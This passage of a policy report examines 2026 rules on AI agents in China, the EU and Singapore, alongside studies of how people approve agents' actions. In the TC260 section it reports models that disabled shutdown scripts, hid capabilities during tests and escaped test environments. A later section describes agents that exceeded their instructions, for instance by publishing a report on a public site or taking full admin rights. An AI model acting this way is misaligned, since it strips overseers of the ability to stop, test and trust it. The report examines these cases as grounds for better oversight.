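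His position would be weaker if he had installed an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on his own computer. Meng notes that OpenClaw's provider cannot automatically be treated as the provider of the AI model behind it. He might then have no promise of a working service from any company, and could well have to bear the loss himself. If an employee's unapproved agent had ordered the curtains for an office, the shop would probably seek payment from the employer. Reed Smith advises companies to ban unapproved agents in their staff handbooks and to name a person responsible for each approved one.

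## June to December 2026: standards, a safety framework and industry pledges

China's first national standard on connecting agents, published seven weeks after the guidelines, gives agents digital identities. This partly solves the problem of finding out whose agent made an unauthorised payment, which a user needs to know before seeking compensation. Over the following months, a city government, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 and a group of technology companies also added to the guidelines, mostly without creating new legal duties.

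### June: digital identities

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which oversees national standards, released the standard "Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection" on 26 June 2026. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes its seven parts, ranging from the overall architecture to identity codes and agents' use of tools. State television said the aim was a unified identity management system for all AI agents.

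Identity systems for software usually rely on a register and a pair of cryptographic keys. Suppose a restaurant's purchasing agent orders vegetables from a wholesaler:

1. The restaurant registers the agent. The registrar issues an identity code and records which company is behind it.
2. The agent gets a private key, which it keeps secret. The matching public key goes into the register.
3. The agent signs its order with the private key and sends the order together with its code.
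4. The wholesaler's system looks up the code, checks the signature against the public key and confirms that the registration is still valid.
5. Both sides keep a copy of the signed order.

If 300 kilos of tomatoes arrive instead of 30, the wholesaler can show which agent placed the order, and the registrar can show who registered that agent. Without the code, the wholesaler might know only that the order came from a rented server.

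The link to a company matters because nobody can sue or fine an agent. China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026) reports that Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the public security ministry, made this point at a computing conference in October. Yu argued that agents need identities that others can recognise, verify and trace, because legal responsibility must fall on the people, organisations and platforms behind them. The restaurant runs the purchasing agent, but a software firm may have built it and a cloud platform may host it, so a code that leads only to the restaurant doesn't show which of the three caused the mistake.

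An identity also doesn't show whether the restaurant authorised the order. 虎嗅网 recommends that agents keep their identities for a long time but receive permissions only as they need them and lose them when the task is done. The purchasing agent could use the same code for years, but its permission to spend 2,000 yuan on Tuesday's vegetables would end with that order. 虎嗅网 divides the emerging system into trust, authorisation and accountability layers, and considers accountability the least mature because no standard exists for dividing responsibility. The June standard belongs mainly to the trust layer.

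Even that layer has gaps. An attacker who steals the private key can sign orders in the restaurant's name. When an agent reads the screen and uses its owner's login, the register helps only if the agent also discloses its own code.

The standard probably isn't binding by itself. Chinese law reserves mandatory national standards mainly for health, safety and national security, and standards for connecting software are normally recommendations. Companies still have a commercial reason to adopt this one, because Cao reports that standardised components should make agents cheaper and faster to develop. It could also become compulsory in practice if the large platforms refused to deal with unregistered agents. 虎嗅网 warns that platforms may block access in the name of security, and an identity check would be a convenient way to do so.

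Industry associations also wrote standards. An alliance of smart-city companies in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district issued *Technical requirements for construction of agents* (2026) on 12 June, which took effect the next day. Such standards are voluntary too.

The interconnection standard fits item 4 of the guidelines much better than item 6. Item 4 covers an internet where agents have identities and can find one another, while item 6 covers who makes decisions. The standard makes an agent's actions easier to trace but gives users no new way to stop or overrule them.

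### July: Xi's statement and Chongqing's plan

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reports. He also asked the authorities to watch both AI's intrinsic risks and the risks derived from it. Hu Xia, a scientist at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, applied the same distinction to agents at the October conference. According to China Youth Daily, Hu's examples of intrinsic risks include hallucinations (confident false outputs) and opaque reasoning. Hu's derived risks include attacks that people carry out with agents.

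A state expert committee had called for permanent human control in nearly the same words in its 2021 ethical norms, but Xi's use of them made it a political priority for officials. Xi's demand created no legal duty for companies and didn't specify which humans should have control. If a ministry could switch off every agent but users could overrule none of them, the country would arguably meet Xi's demand but not item 6.

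About two weeks later, on 31 July, Chongqing's municipal government (重庆市人民政府) issued *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), which shows how a local government might combine control with rapid adoption. The plan covers AI development in the city until 2030. It is addressed to district governments and city departments, so it directs officials but doesn't by itself impose duties on companies.

The plan's headline target for agents is an adoption rate above 90% by 2030, for new AI devices and agents together. This matches the State Council's national target for the same year and has the same weakness, because the plan doesn't specify 90% of what. It also gives no figure for 2025 from which to measure progress. The city government classes the target as indicative, which in Chinese planning means an outcome that officials expect and encourage. It set two other AI targets as binding, which means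 that officials must ensure they are met:

| Target for 2030 | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of new AI devices and agents | 90% | Indicative |
| Illegal information in training data | At most 5% | Binding |
| AI-generated content that passes inspection | At least 90% | Binding |

Both binding targets concern content. None of the plan's targets measures how often agents exceed their users' authorisation, or how often they stop when ordered to. An official in Chongqing could therefore meet every safety target without checking whether anyone can control an agent.

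The text of the plan covers control of agents. The city wants to explore limits on the behaviour of highly autonomous agents, set up a "regulatory sandbox" where companies can test products under supervision, and build a "circuit-breaker" mechanism and "one-click control" into its security systems. High-risk uses would face strict entry conditions and continuing supervision, while regulators would treat low-risk uses leniently. A planned testing platform would assess agents' safety and controllability and certify them by level.

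Several passages of the plan follow the May guidelines closely. It lists the same four kinds of misconduct as item 14 for punishment under a credit system, and repeats item 7's call for guardrails in public, private and specialised places. It does not repeat the user's right to know about an agent's decisions and to have the final say over them. "One-click control" seems to mean a switch for the city or an operator, so a resident using a municipal health agent would not necessarily have one.

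The plan also encourages companies to build agents that keep learning and evolve by themselves. An agent that changes after its safety test is harder to certify, because the test was done on an earlier version. The plan doesn't mention retesting after major changes, though the city could require it.

### September: loss of control in Framework 3.0

TC260 released the third version of its AI safety framework on 14 September, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guided the work and that one of the agency's technical centres helped write it. The first two versions, from 2024 and 2025, treated loss of control mainly as a danger from future systems.

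TC260's *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026), or Framework 3.0, starts with the risks of current agents. Its fifth principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", calls for stronger measures to prevent prominent risks such as "loss of control over agents' behaviour" (智能体行为失控). It also calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency responses, so that AI always remains under human control. The CAC official who explained the guidelines in May had used almost the same expression for an agent that acts in ways its user didn't intend.

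In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of that improvement may go beyond what people can foresee and control. It wants research into shared rules for catastrophic risks. The framework therefore still uses "loss of control" for a wide range of problems, from an agent emailing the wrong customer to an AI that nobody can stop.

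The most striking change concerns models that resist their users. TC260 cites industry reports that some models, when told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and hid their capabilities. Some broke out of their test environments and entered real computer systems to improve their scores. TC260 says such behaviour could let AI evade human intervention and raises new problems for "operational controllability, interruptibility and the validity of safety evaluations".

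All three affect the user's final say. Controllability and interruptibility determine whether a user's order has any effect. The validity of evaluations determines whether anyone can know this in advance, because a model that behaves well only during tests could be wrongly certified. Item 6 gives users authority over an agent's decisions but does not address an agent that ignores its user.

TC260 also treats resistance to shutdown as a technical fault. In 2024 it listed an AI takeover under ethical risks, but Framework 3.0 lists refusing a user's instructions as a model safety risk, alongside hallucinations and attacks by hidden instructions. That makes it a problem for the developer's engineers, who can test for it before release.

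TC260 covers excessive permissions separately, in the part on how people use AI. Poor management of an agent's identity or permissions may lead to stolen credentials, impersonation or excessive authorisation, and the agent may then use tools or carry out sensitive operations beyond its authority. TC260 adds that an agent with a legitimate task may start a cyberattack by itself because breaking in helps it finish the task. If the agent has network access and can run programs, faulty reasoning can lead directly to real operations. This requires both autonomy and wide permissions, which supports the CAC's May diagnosis.

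### Managing an agent from design to retirement

Appendix 2 of Framework 3.0 is a risk management framework for agents. It takes up nine pages in the Chinese text, more than the other two appendices together. 虎嗅网 notes that Framework 3.0 covers the risks of agents at every stage, from design and deployment through instructions, planning, tool use, memory and output to retirement.

The table applies those eight stages to a pharmacy whose agent reorders medicines. The problems in the first seven rows are examples of risks that TC260 lists in the main text. All the controls and the problem in the last row illustrate what a careful company might plan for.

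| Stage | Possible problem | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The agent can't plan reliably when a medicine is out of stock everywhere | The developer makes it hand such cases to a pharmacist |
| Deployment | The agent gets access to patients' records, which it doesn't need | The pharmacy gives it a separate account for stock data only |
| Instructions | It reads "stop running out of insulin" as permission to buy any amount | It states the quantity and price it has understood before it starts |
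| Planning | It drifts from restocking to replacing the supplier | A pharmacist approves any plan that changes a contract |
| Tool use | A supplier's price tool returns false data | The software logs every call and can block an order from outside the model |
| Memory | A false entry records a recalled drug as safe | Staff can inspect and correct what the agent remembers |
| Output | It reports an order that never went through | The pharmacy compares the report with the supplier's confirmation |
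| Retirement | Its login still works a year later | The pharmacy cancels its keys and permissions on the last day |

Looking at the whole life of an agent is useful because the user's final say depends on choices people make at different times. A missing control at one stage can make a well-designed control at another useless. The pharmacist can refuse a change of supplier only if the developer built in a pause at that point. The pause protects the contract only if the agent has no other route, such as an email account it could use to write to a new supplier. If the pharmacist objects afterwards, the log has to show what the agent ordered and when.

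Interruption is the hardest of these to test. A pharmacy can check on the first day whether the agent asks for approval, but it can't easily check whether the agent would stop partway through a long task if that meant failing to complete it. In the shutdown cases that TC260 cites, the models were trying to finish their work. The pharmacy therefore needs a way to stop the agent from outside the model, such as cancelling the agent's access to the supplier's system.

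Framework 3.0 also offers a way to decide how much control an agent needs. One of its principles is to grade risks by a system's setting, capability and scale of use, and to match safeguards to the grade. Item 11 of the guidelines already distinguishes settings and potential impact. Treating scale as a separate factor makes sense for agents because small errors add up when many people use the same version.

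A company applying the framework still has to work out who is responsible for what. TC260 calls for separate safety duties for developers, service providers and users. In its discussion of robots, it acknowledges that unclear responsibility can leave no basis for holding anyone accountable after an accident. A list of duties would help a court decide whether a company had been careless, but it wouldn't set the amount of compensation.

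### How regulators may use the framework

Framework 3.0 is voluntary. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a guidance document, not a mandatory law, in a state television interview, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). But Wen also compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an English version of the interview, adds that companies may win users' trust by adopting the framework's recommendations.

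The comparison with a ruler describes real but indirect pressure on companies. If an agent leaked the addresses of 40,000 customers, the regulator would bring its case under the data protection laws, which require companies to take necessary security measures. It could then ask why the company had given the agent access to all the addresses when TC260 had warned about excessive authorisation. The company could argue that its own safeguards were just as good, but it would have to explain them.

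Officials also expect checks before anything goes wrong. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write the framework, describes a mix of self-assessments by companies, verification by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Spot checks are the most serious of these for a company, because it can't choose the inspector. Companies are also supposed to build safety into every step from design to withdrawal.

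In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, says that China still lacks regular professional testing of safety guardrails and urgently needs it. Without such testing, regulators can hardly verify that an agent's guardrails work.

Outside testers would also need enough access. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments and envisage outside researchers auditing open models. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which the American developer Anthropic supports. A tester who visits once before release can find a missing approval step, but a monitor inside the company would be more likely to notice if an update later removed one.

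### October and November: limits and pledges

Speakers at the October conference were still looking for a simple way to state what agents may not do. China Youth Daily reports one proposal with four limits. An AI would be allowed to plan, improve itself, and use resources and tools, but not to rewrite its ultimate goals, approve its own evolution, acquire more resources or widen its own permissions.

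In the non-binding proposal, the limit on permissions is close to item 6's ban on exceeding the user's authorisation, and the other three go further. Each requires somebody other than the agent to make the decision, so a developer can check, for example, whether the software lets an agent grant itself access. But an agent can do a lot of harm without breaking any of the four. A pharmacy agent with permission to cancel orders could cancel all of them by mistake. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of Ant Group, also said that agents work mainly with natural language, and its ambiguity makes the limits of control hard to define.

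Companies made a more formal promise on 4 November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Twenty founding organisations, among them Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched the "Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, led the group. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures:

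- systems of trust and verification for agents;
- shared infrastructure to connect them;
- compatibility between different developers' systems;
- stronger security;
- better internal governance;
- protection of users' privacy and consumer rights;
- faster deployment in industry and commerce;
- wider access to the basic technology.

About half of these measures would help agents spread, and the rest would make them safer. User protection in this summary means privacy and consumer rights. The summary does not mention the final say over an agent's decisions, although the measure on internal governance could cover it.

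The founding companies promised to take the lead in carrying out the measures and to accept oversight by industry associations and the public. Item 13 of the guidelines had called for this kind of self-regulation. An obvious weakness is that the companies belong to the industry whose associations would supervise them. The public would need information to oversee them, such as a list of the actions each company's agent may take without asking, or figures on how often users reverse what it did.

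The convention still matters more than a pledge by twenty small firms would, because Huawei and Xiaomi make phones, and Tencent and Alibaba run services that many agents need to reach. If a phone maker sets its agent to ask before every payment, that becomes the rule for millions of people who never open the settings. The pledge may also have some legal effect. Chinese competition law forbids misleading advertising, so a company that knowingly and falsely promoted its agent as complying with the convention might face a penalty.

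### Plans for a law

A general AI law could turn these recommendations into duties. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China had stepped up its study of wider laws on AI, according to The Straits Times. On 3 November the NDRC, the planning agency that co-signed the guidelines, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

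A promise to legislate faster gives users nothing to rely on until a law passes. Unlike the guidelines, a law could impose fines when an agent exceeds its user's authorisation, define who counts as the user in an office or a court, and settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. It is uncertain whether a general law would do any of this, because it would also have to cover chips, training data, copyright and many other subjects.

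*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay published the same month in the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Officials read Qiushi essays as a guide to what the Party takes seriously, although the essays are not law.

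The essay and item 6 deal with different dangers. A right to overrule a shopping agent would help little against an AI that was improving itself beyond anyone's control. Worry about the larger danger could still benefit ordinary users if it led to better off-switches and more honest testing, but it could also draw attention away from them and towards national emergency powers. The quality of China's controls on autonomous systems matters more because, as Ofonagoro observes, the country does not appear ready to slow AI development and is instead writing rules to tighten those controls while development continues.

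### Binding rules by December 2026

Chinese authorities do not appear to have published a mandatory standard, a filing rule or a penalty decision specifically on AI agents by early December 2026. The guidelines included plans for mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, but seven months is a short time to write one. Regulators may still have acted, since they can summon a company and tell it to correct a problem without announcing it.

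The most relevant filing rules were written for products other than agents. Providers of human-like AI services must file their algorithms under the April rules, according to AI Spectrum India's *China expands AI governance framework to address agent security challenges*. Many agents that serve the public probably fall under the older rules on algorithms and generative AI. Neither set of rules specifically addresses whether the user can overrule the agent. The June guidelines for banks and insurers cover AI in general rather than agents specifically.

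MIIT's November notice on agents in phones, tablets and wearable devices is the closest of the new documents to an enforceable rule on agents. A ministry notice normally ranks too low to create fines, but MIIT also licenses phones for use on Chinese networks, which could give it considerable influence over manufacturers. However, the notice lets an app's developer refuse to let a pre-installed agent open the app, even when the user wants it to.

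## 2025 and 2026: what a final say needs in order to work

Item 6 gives users the final say over an agent's decisions but does not cover what they need to exercise that right well. Users still have the right to overrule an agent when they don't understand what it has done or have stopped paying attention. The European Union and Singapore have described human oversight in more detail, and several studies from 2026 measured how often people stop an agent that goes too far.

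### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a binding law. Its Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps employers select staff, so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee.

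Suppose a hospital uses an agent to screen 600 applications for nursing jobs. Under Article 14, the recruiter who oversees it must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do and watch it for faults, for example knowing that it often misreads foreign diplomas;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
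- interpret the output correctly, so that a score of 62 means something more than "worse than 70";
- disregard, override or reverse the output, for instance by interviewing someone the agent rejected;
- intervene, or press a "stop" button that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, ideally before it has emailed half of the rejections.

Item 6 of the Chinese guidelines gives users the power to override an agent and a right to know, which is a start towards understanding. Items 2 and 10 promote tools for stopping an agent. But the guidelines do not address whether users can interpret an agent's reports, or whether they come to trust it too much. The nearest provision is a line in item 13 on educating the public about the risks of agents.

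Article 14 is also fairly weak on over-reliance. It only requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, and knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. A recruiter who has been taught about automation bias may still accept the agent's ranking without question when tired. The article goes further in one case, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

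The person who oversees an AI system under the EU Act is different from the user in the Chinese guidelines. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act calls this organisation a "deployer", and the German engineering association VDE points out that the definition excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A man whose phone agent books his holiday therefore has no role under Article 14, and his agent would rarely count as high-risk. Item 6 was written with people like him in mind. Neither text lets the rejected nurse overrule the agent, but the EU at least requires the person who can overrule it to be competent.

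The EU's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending regulation delayed them when it took effect on 27 July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. In December 2026, a company could therefore still sell hiring software that has no stop button without breaching Article 14.

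### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a framework for AI agents in January 2026, more than three months before the Chinese guidelines. It released a new version on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is addressed to organisations that deploy agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance, and much of it is phrased as what organisations "should consider".

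IMDA holds that people can't continuously watch everything agents do once there are many of them, so it wants organisations to set limits before an agent starts work. An agent should have access only to the tools and data it needs, and users should not be able to give it more authority than they have themselves. Where possible, software should enforce these limits.

Organisations should then decide at which points the agent has to wait for a person. IMDA suggests four kinds:

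- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a medical or legal matter;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain sum.

The second kind supplies the rule on irreversible acts that item 6 lacks. In one of IMDA's case studies, a company called Dayos uses an agent for technical support requests. The agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, because the company can easily reverse any mistake. For another 30%, it finds the likely cause and proposes a solution, which an engineer has to approve. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes. These groups resemble the autonomous, authorised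 and user-only decisions in item 6, but are sorted by reversibility and severity.

The most distinctive part of the framework concerns approvals that people give without thinking. IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that state the risk, and a written justification for high-risk decisions. Organisations should check that reviewers know the subject, train them to recognise common mistakes, and measure how often they reject or change an agent's action and how long they take to decide. A reviewer who approves 400 payments in a morning, each within two seconds, is probably not reading them. If nobody is available to approve an action, the agent should not take it.

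One of the more detailed examples comes from the Chinese company Tencent. Its programming agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without asking but needs approval to change them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. When the agent proposes a complicated command, it explains the effects in plain language. If a command looks suspicious, the software asks for approval even if the user has already approved commands of that type.

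### The three texts compared

| | China, item 6 | EU, Article 14 | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Agents in general | High-risk AI systems, whether or not they are agents | Agents that organisations deploy |
| Who oversees | The user | People chosen by the organisation using the system | Reviewers in the organisation, with some choices for users |
| When | The text gives no time | While the system is in use | Before sensitive actions, with monitoring and later audits |
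| Powers | Know about autonomous decisions and have the final say | Understand, interpret, disregard, override, reverse and stop | Approve, reject or edit, and take the agent offline |
| Protection against careless approval | None in item 6 | Awareness of over-reliance, plus competence and training | Training, reviewers' rejection rates and response times |
| Legal force | Policy document without penalties | Binding law, but not before December 2027 | Voluntary guidance |

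The Chinese text has the widest reach, since only item 6 gives a private person a say over an ordinary shopping agent. It also gives the least detail on how that person would exercise it. The three texts differed less in legal force at the end of 2026 than their form suggests, because no company could yet be fined under any of them for poor oversight of an agent.

The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts China's "top-down" approach with Singapore's "bottom-up" one. This fairly describes how the two texts came about and China's list of 19 uses to promote. It fits the control of agents less well, because item 6 leaves most of the sorting of decisions to developers, much as IMDA leaves it to organisations.

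### How often people approve without checking

Programming agents offer the best evidence on approval, because people have used them longest and the software records every click. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

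That figure does not by itself prove carelessness, since most of the requests are harmless. If one request in 200 is dangerous, a user who approves all of them unread will be right 99.5% of the time. But the user also learns from this not to read them.

Anthropic tested this by having a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker, a separate AI program that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

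Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the checker, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and people may well be more careful with their own work. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the environment was just as artificial at the start as at the end.

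The company's usage data show what happens over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of them. Among people with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the moment the agent starts until it stops.)

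Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. This is plausible, and it would suit a final say that works by reversal. But the data cover only the interruptions that took place, so they don't show how often users failed to step in when they should have. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who distrust an agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions with it, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

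### Three kinds of permission, tested on ordinary users

Item 6 applies to everyone, and programmers are not typical users. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

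Yan compared three arrangements. The first group approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model let some actions through and asked people about the rest, including all seven that went too far. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

These choices are close to the three classes in item 6. "Allow" makes a decision autonomous and "ask" makes it subject to authorisation. "Never" is somewhat stricter than a user-only decision, because the agent can't carry out the action even if the user chooses it. The group that set rules beforehand let through the most excessive actions, about 60%, compared with 46% in the group with the AI model and 40% among people who handled every approval themselves.

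The rules failed mainly because people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually agreed. People approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through at the time, and the other 15 ran automatically. Participants in all three groups still felt they had a high degree of control.

The study has limits. Nobody could lose real money, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. Yan later added participants to the third group only, so the comparison is not fully random. Some approvals may also have been sensible. A traveller who accepts $12 of insurance may want it, and under item 6 that approval would make the purchase an authorised decision. It is harder to explain why 12 of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant read their private messages for no reason connected with its task.

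The result suggests a risk for Chinese developers who rely on settings pages. A phone maker could implement item 6 by letting customers sort actions into three lists. But if most customers put nearly everything in the middle list, they have only postponed their decisions until a moment when they are busy.

### Mistakes that look like success

A user who receives an approval request at least knows that there is something to decide, but often the agent just reports that it has finished. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this situation with 36 people, who each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's work was correct in two tasks, contained an error that an automatic test revealed in two, and contained an error that the test missed in the other two. Participants knew from the instructions that passing the test did not guarantee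 correct work.

People readily found the errors the test revealed, but they resolved only 28 of the 71 hidden ones. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished work at four or five out of five. Those who caught an error spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't.

Participants who knew the programming language better resolved more of the hidden errors, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. Beginners resolved about 17% and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught half of the hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, so this last finding needs to be replicated.

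The study supports IMDA's advice that reviewers should know the subject. It weakens the case for a rule that gives the final say to users in general, because people often delegate the tasks they understand least. Someone may ask an agent to fill in a tax return because they find tax returns confusing, which also makes it hard for them to spot a wrong deduction.

Approving an agent's actions without understanding them causes damage outside laboratories too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, for example because it showed a technical command without explaining what would happen to the files. These reports can't be used to estimate how often accidents happen, since people rarely file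 a report when everything goes well.

### When agents exceed their instructions

Careless approval matters because agents sometimes go beyond their instructions, as some did in 2026. Anthropic describes three cases among its own staff in which the automatic checker intervened. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Another was supposed to set up read-only access to billing information but chose a role with full administrative control. A third tried to shut down a very large number of running programs, which would have destroyed other people's work.

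All three agents were doing ordinary jobs. Each treated a routine instruction as permission to do whatever seemed to complete it, and an employee clicking through requests could easily have approved the result.

Item 6's ban on exceeding an authorisation applies whether or not the user notices anything, but its final say over autonomous decisions protects users only if they notice. Careless approval weakens the ban too. If a tired employee clicks "yes" to the administrative role, the developer can argue that the agent was authorised. The more often an agent asks, the more such approvals its developer can collect.

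Fewer and better requests for approval would help. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents but only 3% of individual requests. People may have more opinions about plans, so the difference doesn't prove they read plans more carefully. Still, a plan shows what the agent intends to do, and someone organizing a wedding can judge "replace the caterer" more easily than 40 separate emails and payments.

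Agents can also identify some of the points where they need a user's input. In the same company's usage data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This leaves less for the user to catch, but it depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, and an agent that confidently misunderstands an instruction is unlikely to ask.

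### The argument for hard limits

Geopolitechs counters American scenarios of runaway agents by citing unnamed Chinese experts, who rely on shutdown and on caps on computing power, credit and access. The caps also address these worries, because they work whether or not a user is paying attention. For example, an agent limited to 300 yuan a day can't spend more than that even if its owner is asleep.

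With a daily ceiling of C and d days before somebody notices, an agent can waste at most:

maximum loss = C × d

If an agent starts ordering unneeded kitchen equipment while its owner is in hospital for 12 days, the owner can therefore lose up to 3,600 yuan. That loss is unpleasant but limited, and a cap on total spending or an expiry date would reduce it further.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes a passage in the EU AI Act's introductory recitals that calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. IMDA's preference for limits enforced by software follows the same reasoning.

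Each limit covers some failures and leaves others:

| Limit | What it contains | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Quota on computing or actions | An agent that repeats a task all night | A single harmful action |
| Spending ceiling | A purchase for 40,000 yuan | Small wrong purchases, and harm that isn't financial |
| Restricted access | Deletion of files the agent can only read | Misuse of the access it really needs |
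| Shutdown | Further damage once somebody has noticed | Everything the agent did before that |

The limits work best against large, measurable losses and do much less about ordinary misjudgements. A travel-booking agent with a spending limit of 5,000 yuan can still make a 900-yuan booking for the wrong city. An agent with permission to send email can send a patient's test results to the wrong address without spending anything or exceeding its permissions. Shutdown also depends on somebody noticing the problem, unless software triggers it automatically.

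A series of permitted steps can add up to a result that the user would have forbidden. For example, a company may let an agent read its customer list, save files to a shared folder and invite outside partners to that folder. Each action is allowed, but together they give another firm the customer list. A limit on any one of the three would prevent this but would also block useful work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests approval screens designed for this problem, which show a reviewer how a request connects with earlier steps.

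Agents that meet a limit may also look for another way to do the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that users often want this, such as when an agent finds a way to finish without sensitive data. It becomes overreach if the user objected to the whole idea rather than to one way of doing it. The agent that turned to a public website after its internal upload failed had met this sort of obstacle. A useful limit therefore has to cover the outcome, in that case the report leaving the company, and not only the first way of reaching it.

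People also have to choose the limits, and inattention is a problem at that earlier stage too. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without their approval. Most of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether. If phone users behave similarly, many will raise a spending limit the first time it interrupts a purchase and never lower it.

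The experts' argument is probably stronger for everyday losses than for the scenarios it was meant to answer. A shopping agent has no reason to try to get around its spending limit, but a much more capable system might find a way around its limits. China's Framework 3.0 cites industry reports of models that broke out of their test environments. These cases show that limits on access can fail, which is a reason to have several independent limits.

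The guidelines set no ceilings or quotas, so the strength of these limits depends on the companies that build and deploy agents. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in one of IMDA's case studies, shows how strict they can be. Before its payroll agent starts each month, the director of human resources sets which employee records it may use, which expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms, even if the director is on holiday. But the agent can still pay an employee's claim for a taxi ride that never took place if the fare is below the limit.
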